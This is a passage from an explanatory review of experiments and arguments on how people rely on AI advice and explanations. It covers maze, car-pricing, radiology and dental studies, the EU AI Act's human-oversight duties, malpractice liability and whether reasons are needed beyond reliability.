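Where people can check answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person has to pick the right label for an image from 1,000 options. She is right 80% of the time alone, and the AI is right 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy is

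0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

### How well verification fits earlier results

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation allowed verification | Complementary performance | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
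| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. They recorded verifiability as yes or no, though they say it is a matter of degree, so some classifications were open to judgement. The five successes came from mazes and question answering, where answers are unusually easy to check, so the type of task could explain the pattern just as well as the type of explanation.

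The argument does help explain some results from other experiments. For example, annotations on brain scans helped clinicians, but explanations of reoffending predictions did not help anyone.

Fok and Weld's account has more trouble with explanations that do harm. If readers can't check an explanation, it should leave them no worse off than the AI's answer alone. But in the experiment on moles by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice harmed lay people more when it came with a written explanation. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can increase trust in an AI whether or not it is right, but that effect is separate from verification and has a different cause. Their account also has trouble with the benefit that Bansal and colleagues found with book reviews, where highlighted words made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, even though highlights can't verify a verdict on a review.

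### Whether checking is worth the effort

People who can check an AI's answer don't always do it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, treats over-reliance as a choice. A person can copy the AI's answer, solve the task alone or use the explanation to check the answer, and tends to choose the option with the most benefit for the effort. The researchers suspect that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

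In an example with invented numbers, an AI picks the right exit from a large maze 80% of the time. A person who solves the maze alone is right 95% of the time, but she would pay 10 cents to avoid the effort. Checking a route drawn by the AI takes 1 cent of effort. In the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong, the route crosses a wall, so she notices and solves the maze herself. Checking therefore takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 cents of effort, and she is right in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 99% of cases. If the AI instead writes the route as a list of directions, following them takes 8 cents of effort, and the average rises to 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 cents.

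| Expected value to her, in cents | Right answer pays 1 cent | Right answer pays 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the AI | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| Solve the maze alone | −9.1 | 37.5 |
| Check a drawn route | −2.0 | 46.5 |
| Check a written route | −9.0 | 39.5 |

If a right answer earns 1 cent, the decision-maker copies the AI's answer whatever explanation comes with it. If it earns 50 cents, she checks a drawn route, but if the same route is described in writing, she ignores the description and copies the AI. Checking a drawn route becomes worthwhile once a right answer earns about 16 cents.

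Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a general rule for choosing between copying and solving. Let P(AI) and P(H) be the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of effort. A rational person copies the AI when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β).

With the 50-cent reward and no penalty, the right-hand side is 0.95 − 10/50 = 0.75. The AI's accuracy of 0.80 is above that, so she copies the AI even though she knows it is less accurate than she is. Her choice involves no bias or misunderstanding, and more information about the AI would not change it.

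### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

The first study, with 340 people, compared the AI's answer alone with the answer plus a drawn route. The second added 170 people who got written directions, and the third added 31 who saw routes that made the AI's errors more obvious. In the fourth, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. In the table, a positive number means people followed wrong advice more often in the condition named first. The numbers are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points.

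| Comparison | Difference in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone: medium vs easy maze | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Easy maze: answer alone vs drawn route | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium maze: answer alone vs drawn route | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard maze: answer alone vs drawn route | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium maze: written vs drawn route | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard maze: written vs drawn route | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
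| Hard maze: 1 cent vs 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

People copied more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. A drawn route clearly reduced this copying only in the hard maze, where it saved the most work, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium maze too. Higher pay also reduced over-reliance. In the third study, when the part of the route beyond the wall appeared in blue, nobody followed the AI's wrong answers. Only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong answers each, but the result is evidence against the idea that people always accept some wrong advice.

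The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer for doing it with an explanation. The lower amount changed after each choice to approach the point where they would value both options equally. On average, they gave up 17 more credits for a drawn route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

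These results fit the account well, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the groups with written directions and more obvious errors after the first study and compared them with people from that study, so they did not assign everyone at random. They also analysed pay and explanations in separate models, and they don't report testing whether a drawn route helps more when a right answer pays more, as the example above implies it should.

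The first three studies paid participants a flat fee with no bonus for accuracy. Participants who cared only about money should have copied every answer, yet drawn routes reduced over-reliance in hard mazes. Participants must have wanted to be right for other reasons, and some said they enjoyed the mazes. Counting such motives is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, because a researcher can explain almost any result by assuming a benefit that nobody measured.

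Before using mazes, the researchers twice tried a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia while the AI highlighted the relevant text. The expected effects did not seem large, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the figures. They think the longer texts were too easy to skim, and many participants described skimming or searching. If so, making the AI's answers easier to check may help only on tasks that are very laborious without that help.

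Pay also changed behaviour in an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, in which 180 people classified distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a further 6 for solving the image independently when the AI's confidence was low. The second scheme reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When a smaller bonus applied to every image, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. The experiment shows that money can change reliance, but not that people had relied on the AI to save effort, because the bonus directly rewarded them for not taking its advice.

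### Whether an explanation persuades whatever it contains

People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a well-known psychology experiment in which people agreed more often to a request to use a photocopier when it came with a reason that added no information, "because I have to make copies". They also describe an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. This evidence makes the account plausible but doesn't establish it, because people can trust a system without relying on its advice.

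*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications, along with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts.

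Half the participants saw only the overall advice. The other half also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some participants in each half got written explanations. The explanations produced the small gains in appropriate reliance already mentioned (2.1 and 3.8 percentage points), but they didn't clearly help people tell right advice from wrong.

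The combined effect of both additions shows how that can happen. Compared with people who saw only the overall advice, those who saw everything followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). They therefore followed right advice 9.6 points more and wrong advice 8.4 points more. Since three-quarters of the advice was right, their overall accuracy rose by

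0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points.

It reached 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI every time.

The separate assessments provide the clearest evidence of persuasion. The researchers arranged the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right.

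| | Assessments hidden | Assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, advice right: people follow it | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| They agree, advice wrong: people override it | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| They disagree, advice right: people follow it | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| They disagree, advice wrong: people override it | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the assessments agreed, they caught a third fewer of the AI's mistakes. Seeing that the assessments disagreed made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected it to make people more cautious.

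Relying on agreement was understandable, because outside an experiment two sources that agree are often more reliable than two that don't, and participants got no feedback that could have taught them otherwise. But both assessments came from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice, so even in ordinary use their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers. Mishra and colleagues suggest varying whether the sources are independent, how many agree, and whether agreement predicts accuracy. This would help show whether people were following a majority or treating agreement as evidence.

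The evidence on the written explanations is less clear, because the experiment was too small to show whether they made people more likely to follow advice in general, right or wrong, or slightly better at judging it.

In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in over-reliance between written directions and the AI's answer alone at any level of difficulty. This counts against the simplest version of the persuasion account, in which any explanation makes an AI look competent, because written directions should then have increased over-reliance even among people who didn't follow them. However, the researchers had deliberately removed features that might build trust, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions". Bare directions such as "left, up, right" also sound less expert than a fluent paragraph about a car's condition.

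### When the explanation distracts from the case

An explanation can also do harm by drawing attention away from the case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some participants saw how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others did not. Both groups saw the same apartments and predictions.

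The important test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars to the model's prediction, which was far too high. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though they should have been better able to notice the error. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

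Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the transparent model's extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the apartment's odd layout. Transparency is unlikely to have made the model more convincing, because on ordinary apartments people followed a transparent model with two features no more closely than a black box with eight.

Their other two experiments support this. In one, people estimated all the prices before they were introduced to the model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the other, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model on that apartment when there was no warning (p < 0.001), but it made no significant difference when there was one (p = 0.996).

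The warning only directed people's attention to the apartment and gave no information about the model, so the problem can't have been that they were unable to recognise the error. The analyst may likewise study a heatmap so closely that she misses damage elsewhere in the photograph. However, the apartment experiments used one type of model and very few unusual cases, and a table of coefficients takes more work to read than most explanations.

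### Evidence that bears on more than one account

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came close to testing verification against persuasion. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group had the full article. Another had the three passages that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer.

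The passages and the explanations both saved time. People with the passages judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more of the wrong ones, so saving effort is not enough to make people better at catching errors. The passages gave readers something to check the answer against, whereas the explanations mostly gave reasons to accept it. Some explanations for wrong answers revealed the mistake, and the researchers kept these in, so explanations that always supported the answer might have done more harm. No group saw the answer without support, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations were worse than nothing.

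*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises research on language models that found a similar split. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they had sources, which they could use to check the answer, or when the explanation contradicted itself, which gave them a reason to check.

People seem to recognise the value of evidence they can check. In Sun's fact-checking experiment, 208 participants rated the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Those who reported relying more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also found a small correlation between trusting the AI and using its explanations (r = 0.26). The explanations may have built that trust, but people who already trusted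 the AI may also have felt less need to look at the evidence.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

The verification and effort accounts are easy to confuse because both predict that a quick, conclusive check will help people reject wrong advice. Their predictions differ when such a check is available but people have little reason to use it. The persuasion account's predictions differ from those of the other two when an explanation contains nothing to check.

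An experiment with hard mazes could test all three accounts. Participants would see the AI's answer alone, with a drawn route, or with an empty reason such as "The system compared all four exits and selected the best match". They would earn either 1 cent or 50 cents for a right answer. For each account, the table shows how over-reliance should change, compared with the answer alone at the same pay, if only that account were true.

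| | Verification | Effort | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn route, 1 cent | Falls | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Drawn route, 50 cents | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Empty reason, either pay | No change | No change | Rises |

Persuasion can't be the only reason, because drawn routes reduced over-reliance in the maze studies. But explanations could still persuade people who can't or don't check them. If empty reasons were found to increase over-reliance, the effect of an explanation in practice would depend on how much of it the reader could check. That would fit the mole and maze experiments together better than any single account does.

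Researchers normally ask for a first answer before showing the advice, but in this experiment participants would then have already done the work that the explanation is supposed to save. A separate group could solve the mazes alone instead. Every maze should appear in every condition, so that an easy maze doesn't make one kind of explanation look more effective. The software should record how long people spend on the route, since Mishra and colleagues could not tell whether their participants had ignored the separate assessments or never looked at them. Another group could see the drawn route with a reminder to look for walls. If the reminder helped people who had already spent time on the route, inattention would explain their mistakes better than unwillingness to make the effort.

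The experiment would have to be fairly large, because over-reliance can be measured only when the AI is wrong. With 15 mazes and an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person sees three wrong answers. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40% requires roughly 390 decisions on wrong answers per group, or 130 people. The actual number would be somewhat higher because one person's decisions tend to be alike. The six main groups would need at least 800 people, slightly more than Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited for all five of their studies.

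## What must the reader of an explanation know and be free to do?

A reader can check a route drawn through a maze if she can recognise a wall, but most explanations require more of her. To accept right advice and reject wrong advice, she needs a view of the case that doesn't come from the AI, knowledge of the subject, an idea of what the tool can and can't show, and a fair estimate of her own skill. She also needs the time and authority to overrule the AI. Much of the evidence comes from comparing people who already differed in these respects, so it shows who copes well more reliably than it shows why.

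### A view of her own

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while deciding whether to overrule an AI. Half judged whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation.

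For eight of the cases, participants saw a feature-based explanation from LIME, shown as a bar chart of weights for incomes and as coloured words for biographies. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

People used three kinds of intuition to overrule the AI. The first was a strong view of the outcome. One participant knew what truck drivers can earn and ignored the AI's prediction about a truck driver. The second was about particular features. One person noticed that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct". The third was about the AI's limits, and people used it most readily when they saw that the AI had been wrong about similar cases.

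People with only a weak opinion about the outcome studied the explanation more closely and tended to defer to the AI's prediction if they found nothing wrong with the explanation. In eight of the income cases explained with feature weights, a participant who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong prediction. In five of those eight, the participant admitted they had little idea of the answer.

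The display could also stop people from forming their own view. The coloured words were part of the biography, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading. The similar cases were separate from the text, so people could read the biography first.

| Accuracy | Incomes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With AI and feature-based explanation | 60.6% | 64.4% |
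| With AI and example-based explanation | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People shown examples did better than they or the AI did alone. The sample was small, though, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud also makes people attend to explanations they might otherwise skip. Nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the experiment can't show what either kind of explanation added to the prediction alone.

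The published counts suggest why the examples helped. The table below pools both tasks and covers only the cases where the AI was wrong.

| Shown with the wrong prediction | Final answer right | First right, stayed right | First wrong, became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based explanation | 16 of 78 | 13 of 31 | 3 of 47 |
| Examples, AI wrong about both | 20 of 23 | 13 of 15 | 7 of 8 |
| Examples, AI right about one or both | 14 of 55 | 11 of 23 | 3 of 32 |

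Nearly all of the advantage came from cases where the AI was wrong about both examples as well as the case itself. In other cases, people did little better than with feature weights. Errors on both examples were also a perfectly reliable warning in this set of cases, because the AI never made them when it was right about the case itself. A larger set would surely include some false alarms.

The last two columns show how much a person's own view matters. Without the double warning, participants whose first answer was right resisted the AI's wrong prediction nearly half the time, while those whose first answer was wrong hardly ever found the right one. But a person's own view can also be mistaken when the AI is right. In those cases, participants reached the right answer 25 of 35 times with feature-based explanations and 26 of 42 times with examples.

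### Knowledge of the subject

Experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but it still makes them much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

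| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column shows accuracy with correct advice, so the gap between the columns is larger than the harm wrong advice does compared with no advice. The run of ten correct suggestions also gave readers reason to trust the advice. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though the groups hardly differed when it was correct. An evaluation that used only correct suggestions would therefore have shown little benefit from experience.

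A dental trial published in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, and summarised in *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026), found a similar but more limited difference. Sixty dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss between the roots of teeth on radiographs. A third had no AI, a third saw the AI's findings marked on the image, and a third read them as text.

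Accuracy was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with marks and 84.4% with text. The differences were not significant, but students who saw the marks agreed significantly more with wrong advice on a few difficult teeth, including one molar. Yesil concludes that students "blindly followed" the marks, which is too strong for a result that depends on so few cases. Something about those teeth may explain the result, as with the burnt-down house in the study by Morrison and colleagues.

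Beginners also have the most to gain from an AI that is better than they are. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists looked for early decay on 369 tooth surfaces, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with an AI's marks on the images. The table gives the odds ratio for a more accurate assessment with the AI, where a ratio above 1 is an improvement.

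| | Odds ratio with AI marks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.21 | 1.01 to 1.45 |
| General dentists | 1.10 | 0.92 to 1.36 |
| Dental radiologists | 0.87 | 0.73 to 1.05 |

Only the students' result is significant, but the order of the groups' results makes sense. On a measure of agreement with an expert panel, where 1 is perfect, the students scored 0.59 alone, the AI 0.67 and the radiologists 0.75. All three groups' assessments moved towards the AI's. This shift helps people who are less accurate than the AI and can hurt people who are more accurate, even if none of them can tell its correct marks from its incorrect ones. *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* likewise reports that AI help led early-career dentists to find more decay without more false alarms.

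A gain for novices is therefore weak evidence that they understood the marks.

### Knowledge of the tool

A reader also needs to know what an explanation leaves out. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (2025), using TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts fight human trafficking by identifying hotel rooms in photographs. The analyst submits a photograph, and the system returns the most similar rooms from its database. The most similar room is often in a different hotel, so she has to compare the details herself.

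The explanation was a heatmap of the regions that made two photographs similar to the AI. In one pair, it highlighted the decorative scarves across the beds. On close inspection, the scarves had different stripes, and the lamps outside the highlighted area were different too. In another pair, where both photographs came from the same hotel, the AI had not relied on the artwork, which looked alike in both rooms and would have helped confirm the match. A reader who assumes the heatmap shows all the evidence would misjudge the first pair and miss a useful clue in the second.

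In the experiment, 54 people from a college campus tried to identify four hotels, and about half of them could switch the heatmaps on. The researchers scored each answer 1 if the right hotel came first on the participant's list, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, with 0 if it was missing. On the two hard photographs, the average score was 0.69 with heatmaps available and 0.63 without, but the difference was not significant. The analysis left out seven people who had the heatmaps but never opened them, so the comparison is no longer fully random.

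Wazzan and colleagues then divided participants by AI literacy. People with high literacy did significantly better on the hard photographs (p = 0.002), but they opened the heatmaps about half as often, 4.2 times on average compared with 7.9 for people with low literacy. The high-literacy group also enlarged more images and concentrated on those the AI had ranked highest. Several of them said they compared headboards, lamps or beds first and then used the heatmap to confirm what they thought. No one with low literacy mentioned the heatmap when describing their approach.

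This suggests that people who understand the tool treat the heatmap as a second opinion. But the study measured literacy with a single question, which asked people to describe how reverse image search works, and two researchers rated the answers. People who wrote good answers may have been more careful in general, which would also help them match hotel rooms, so the result doesn't show that teaching people about heatmaps would improve their decisions. It also doesn't show that the heatmaps were useless to the less literate group. That group's median score was 0.75 with heatmaps and 0.37 without, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

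### A fair estimate of her own skill

Whether to follow advice depends partly on who is more likely to be right, and people can misjudge their own accuracy. In the earlier worked example, the analyst was right about 70 houses in 100 and the AI about 80. If she believes she is the better judge and keeps her own answer whenever they disagree, she gets 70 right, ten fewer than if she had copied the AI. Explaining the AI's grade would not correct her opinion of her own accuracy.

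In 2023, Gaole He and colleagues studied how the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less skilled people to overestimate their performance, affects reliance on AI advice. In their study, 249 people answered logical reasoning questions with AI advice. People who overestimated themselves tended to rely too little on the AI. Explanations that broke down the logic of the AI's answer improved neither their self-assessment nor their reliance. A tutorial showing that the AI could be wrong helped those who had overestimated themselves, but it could make reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves.

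That last result is a problem for training design, because the same lesson can change two people's behavior in different ways when only one of them needs to change. Showing each person their own results and the AI's on the same cases would be safer, and it is another use for the outcome feedback that most experiments omit.

Confidence during the task isn't a reliable guide either. In the experiment on tooth decay, the AI's marks raised confidence in all three groups, including the radiologists, whose accuracy did not improve. In the trial on bone loss, faculty members who saw marks were less confident afterwards than students. The more literate hotel searchers also felt less sure with heatmaps (a median of 3 out of 5, against 4 without), though they performed just as well. Some of this lost confidence may be healthy doubt, but it could equally lead experts to abandon correct answers.

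### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these requirements legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and any features that help explain its output.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

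- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 adds that the organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

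None of this requires a provider to attach an explanation to every output. A hospital could meet the duty to make outputs interpretable through good instructions and training, and the evidence on heatmaps suggests it would lose little by leaving them out. The Act also sets no minimum time for a decision, so a radiologist may be entitled to override the AI but have too many scans to give any of them a second look.

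These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Under the amended timetable, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including many medical devices.

### The price of disagreeing

A right to override the AI is less useful if exercising it is legally risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In the main experiment, from 2025, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The brain bleed figures come from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study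 finds* (2025).

| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and its error rate | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the difference between 56% and 73% is a penalty for overruling an AI that was right. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors who also learned how often the AI raises false alarms were less severe. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

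The penalty matters because a radiologist might face a jury for wrongly dismissing a real finding, but never for correctly dismissing a false alarm. One who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to follow the AI, or at least order another scan, even when the explanation has convinced her that the AI is wrong. The explanation can't help much if she doesn't act on what she concludes from it.

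Similar pressure exists outside radiology. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation before the patient came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added Germans. The Germans included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. Participants rated the physician's decision from 1 to 7, with 7 the most reasonable.

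The researchers found that accepting a recommendation of standard care seemed more reasonable than rejecting it, but accepting a non-standard recommendation seemed about as reasonable as rejecting it. Sorting the results by the dose the patient received makes them easier to interpret.

| | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
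| American public | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the physician's average reasonableness rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the physician chose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A physician who rejects non-standard advice and gives the standard dose is therefore rated almost the same as one who follows the advice. The AI's support also raised the average in the German samples, though not always significantly. The effects are small, and every average is on the reasonable side of the scale. A slightly lower rating is also far from showing that a physician would lose a lawsuit.

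Radiologists can reduce the penalty by reading the scan before they see the AI's result. In a follow-up experiment, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Reading twice in this way follows the answer-advice-answer design and gives the radiologist the independent view that people needed in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but it takes longer. AJMC (2026), a managed-care news site, notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

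Practicing radiologists may worry less than these experiments imply they should. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of a chest X-ray tool in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. The evaluation was qualitative, though, and British malpractice law differs from American law. The American Medical Association takes the risk seriously, and in November 2026 it called for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

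The mock-jury experiments varied what the AI found and what jurors knew about it, but not whether the radiologist had an explanation. An explanation might protect her if she recorded why she rejected the AI's finding, for example because the AI had marked an old scar. It might count against her if a lawyer could show the jury a heatmap over the bleed she missed. Researchers could test both possibilities with the same invented cases.

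### Are reasons necessary at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision-maker needs to know why an AI gives its advice, or only how often the advice is right. Alex John London made the best-known case for reliability in 2019. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Medicine has also had many persuasive theories that turned out to be false. On this view, requiring explanations could harm patients by favouring systems that are easier to understand over more accurate ones. Experiments partly support London, since explanations have rarely improved decisions much beyond what advice alone achieves.

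In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens described a difficulty that arises when a doctor and an AI disagree. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18 cases in 100, and each will be right in nine of them. The doctor can't use their accuracy records to decide which to believe in any of the 18. If a colleague disagreed with her, she would ask for his reasons and might learn that he had seen something she had missed.

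A defender of reliability can answer that the doctor needs better statistics. A record for similar patients, or a confidence score for this one, could separate some of the nine cases from the other nine without giving any reasons. Chen and colleagues' examples worked largely this way. People overruled the AI mostly because they could see it had been wrong about two similar cases, and they didn't need to know how it had reached any of its predictions. I think this is the strongest reply, and it suggests that some of what researchers call explanation is really evidence of reliability.

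Testing a model on past records fails when those records are misleading. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the model's accuracy, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. A doctor who saw what the model had learned about asthma would know at once that something was wrong.

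London's side can fairly object that those tests measured the wrong thing, and that a trial of the model in use would have exposed the danger. But that trial would have harmed patients, and the doctor could find the danger safely by reading the rule. She also needed to know about asthma, which she could not have learned from the model's record.

Kate Vredenburgh argues that people affected by a decision need explanations so that they can speak up for themselves within institutions that have power over them. A man refused parole can dispute the claim that he missed an appointment, but knowing that the system is right 80% of the time doesn't help him challenge the decision. This is a good argument for institutions to explain their decisions, though it doesn't show that officials decide more accurately after reading the explanations.

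Reasons therefore help the official or the doctor most when she knows something that the AI's record doesn't cover. They must also be the factors that actually produced the model's output. A fluent paragraph about the pneumonia patient's age and blood pressure would have sounded sensible but left out the asthma.

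## What happens when the explanation itself is wrong?

Wrong explanations can lead people to reject correct advice, especially people who know little about the subject. The evidence that they also damage people's knowledge afterwards is weaker than researchers have suggested. In both cases, the explanation is wrong about the world, such as what a bird looks like, and readers may notice the error. An explanation can also misdescribe how the model reached its output, and readers have almost no chance of noticing that.

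### Four combinations of advice and explanation

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) used a task in which an AI names the bird in a photograph and adds a sentence describing it. They chose this task because an AI can name the right species and still describe it wrongly. They counted a description as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the photograph showed a different bird. The table gives an example of each combination of correct or incorrect name and description. The goldfinch example comes from *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a shorter paper by the same team.

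| AI's label | Description | Does it fit the named species? | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnolia warbler (right) | Yellow belly, black stripes on the breast, grey head | Yes | Accept the label |
| Cerulean warbler (right) | Small, with a white belly and a grey head | No, this species has no grey head | Accept the label and ignore the description |
| American goldfinch (wrong) | Small and yellow, with black and white wings | Yes | Compare the description with the photograph and reject the label |
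| Yellow-billed cuckoo (wrong) | White, with a black wing and a large black beak | No, this species is brown with a white belly | Reject the label |

Someone who knows a little about birds may notice the mistake about the cerulean warbler's head and conclude that the label is wrong too, unless she can identify the bird herself. Correct grades with misplaced marks posed a similar problem in the damage-grading study.

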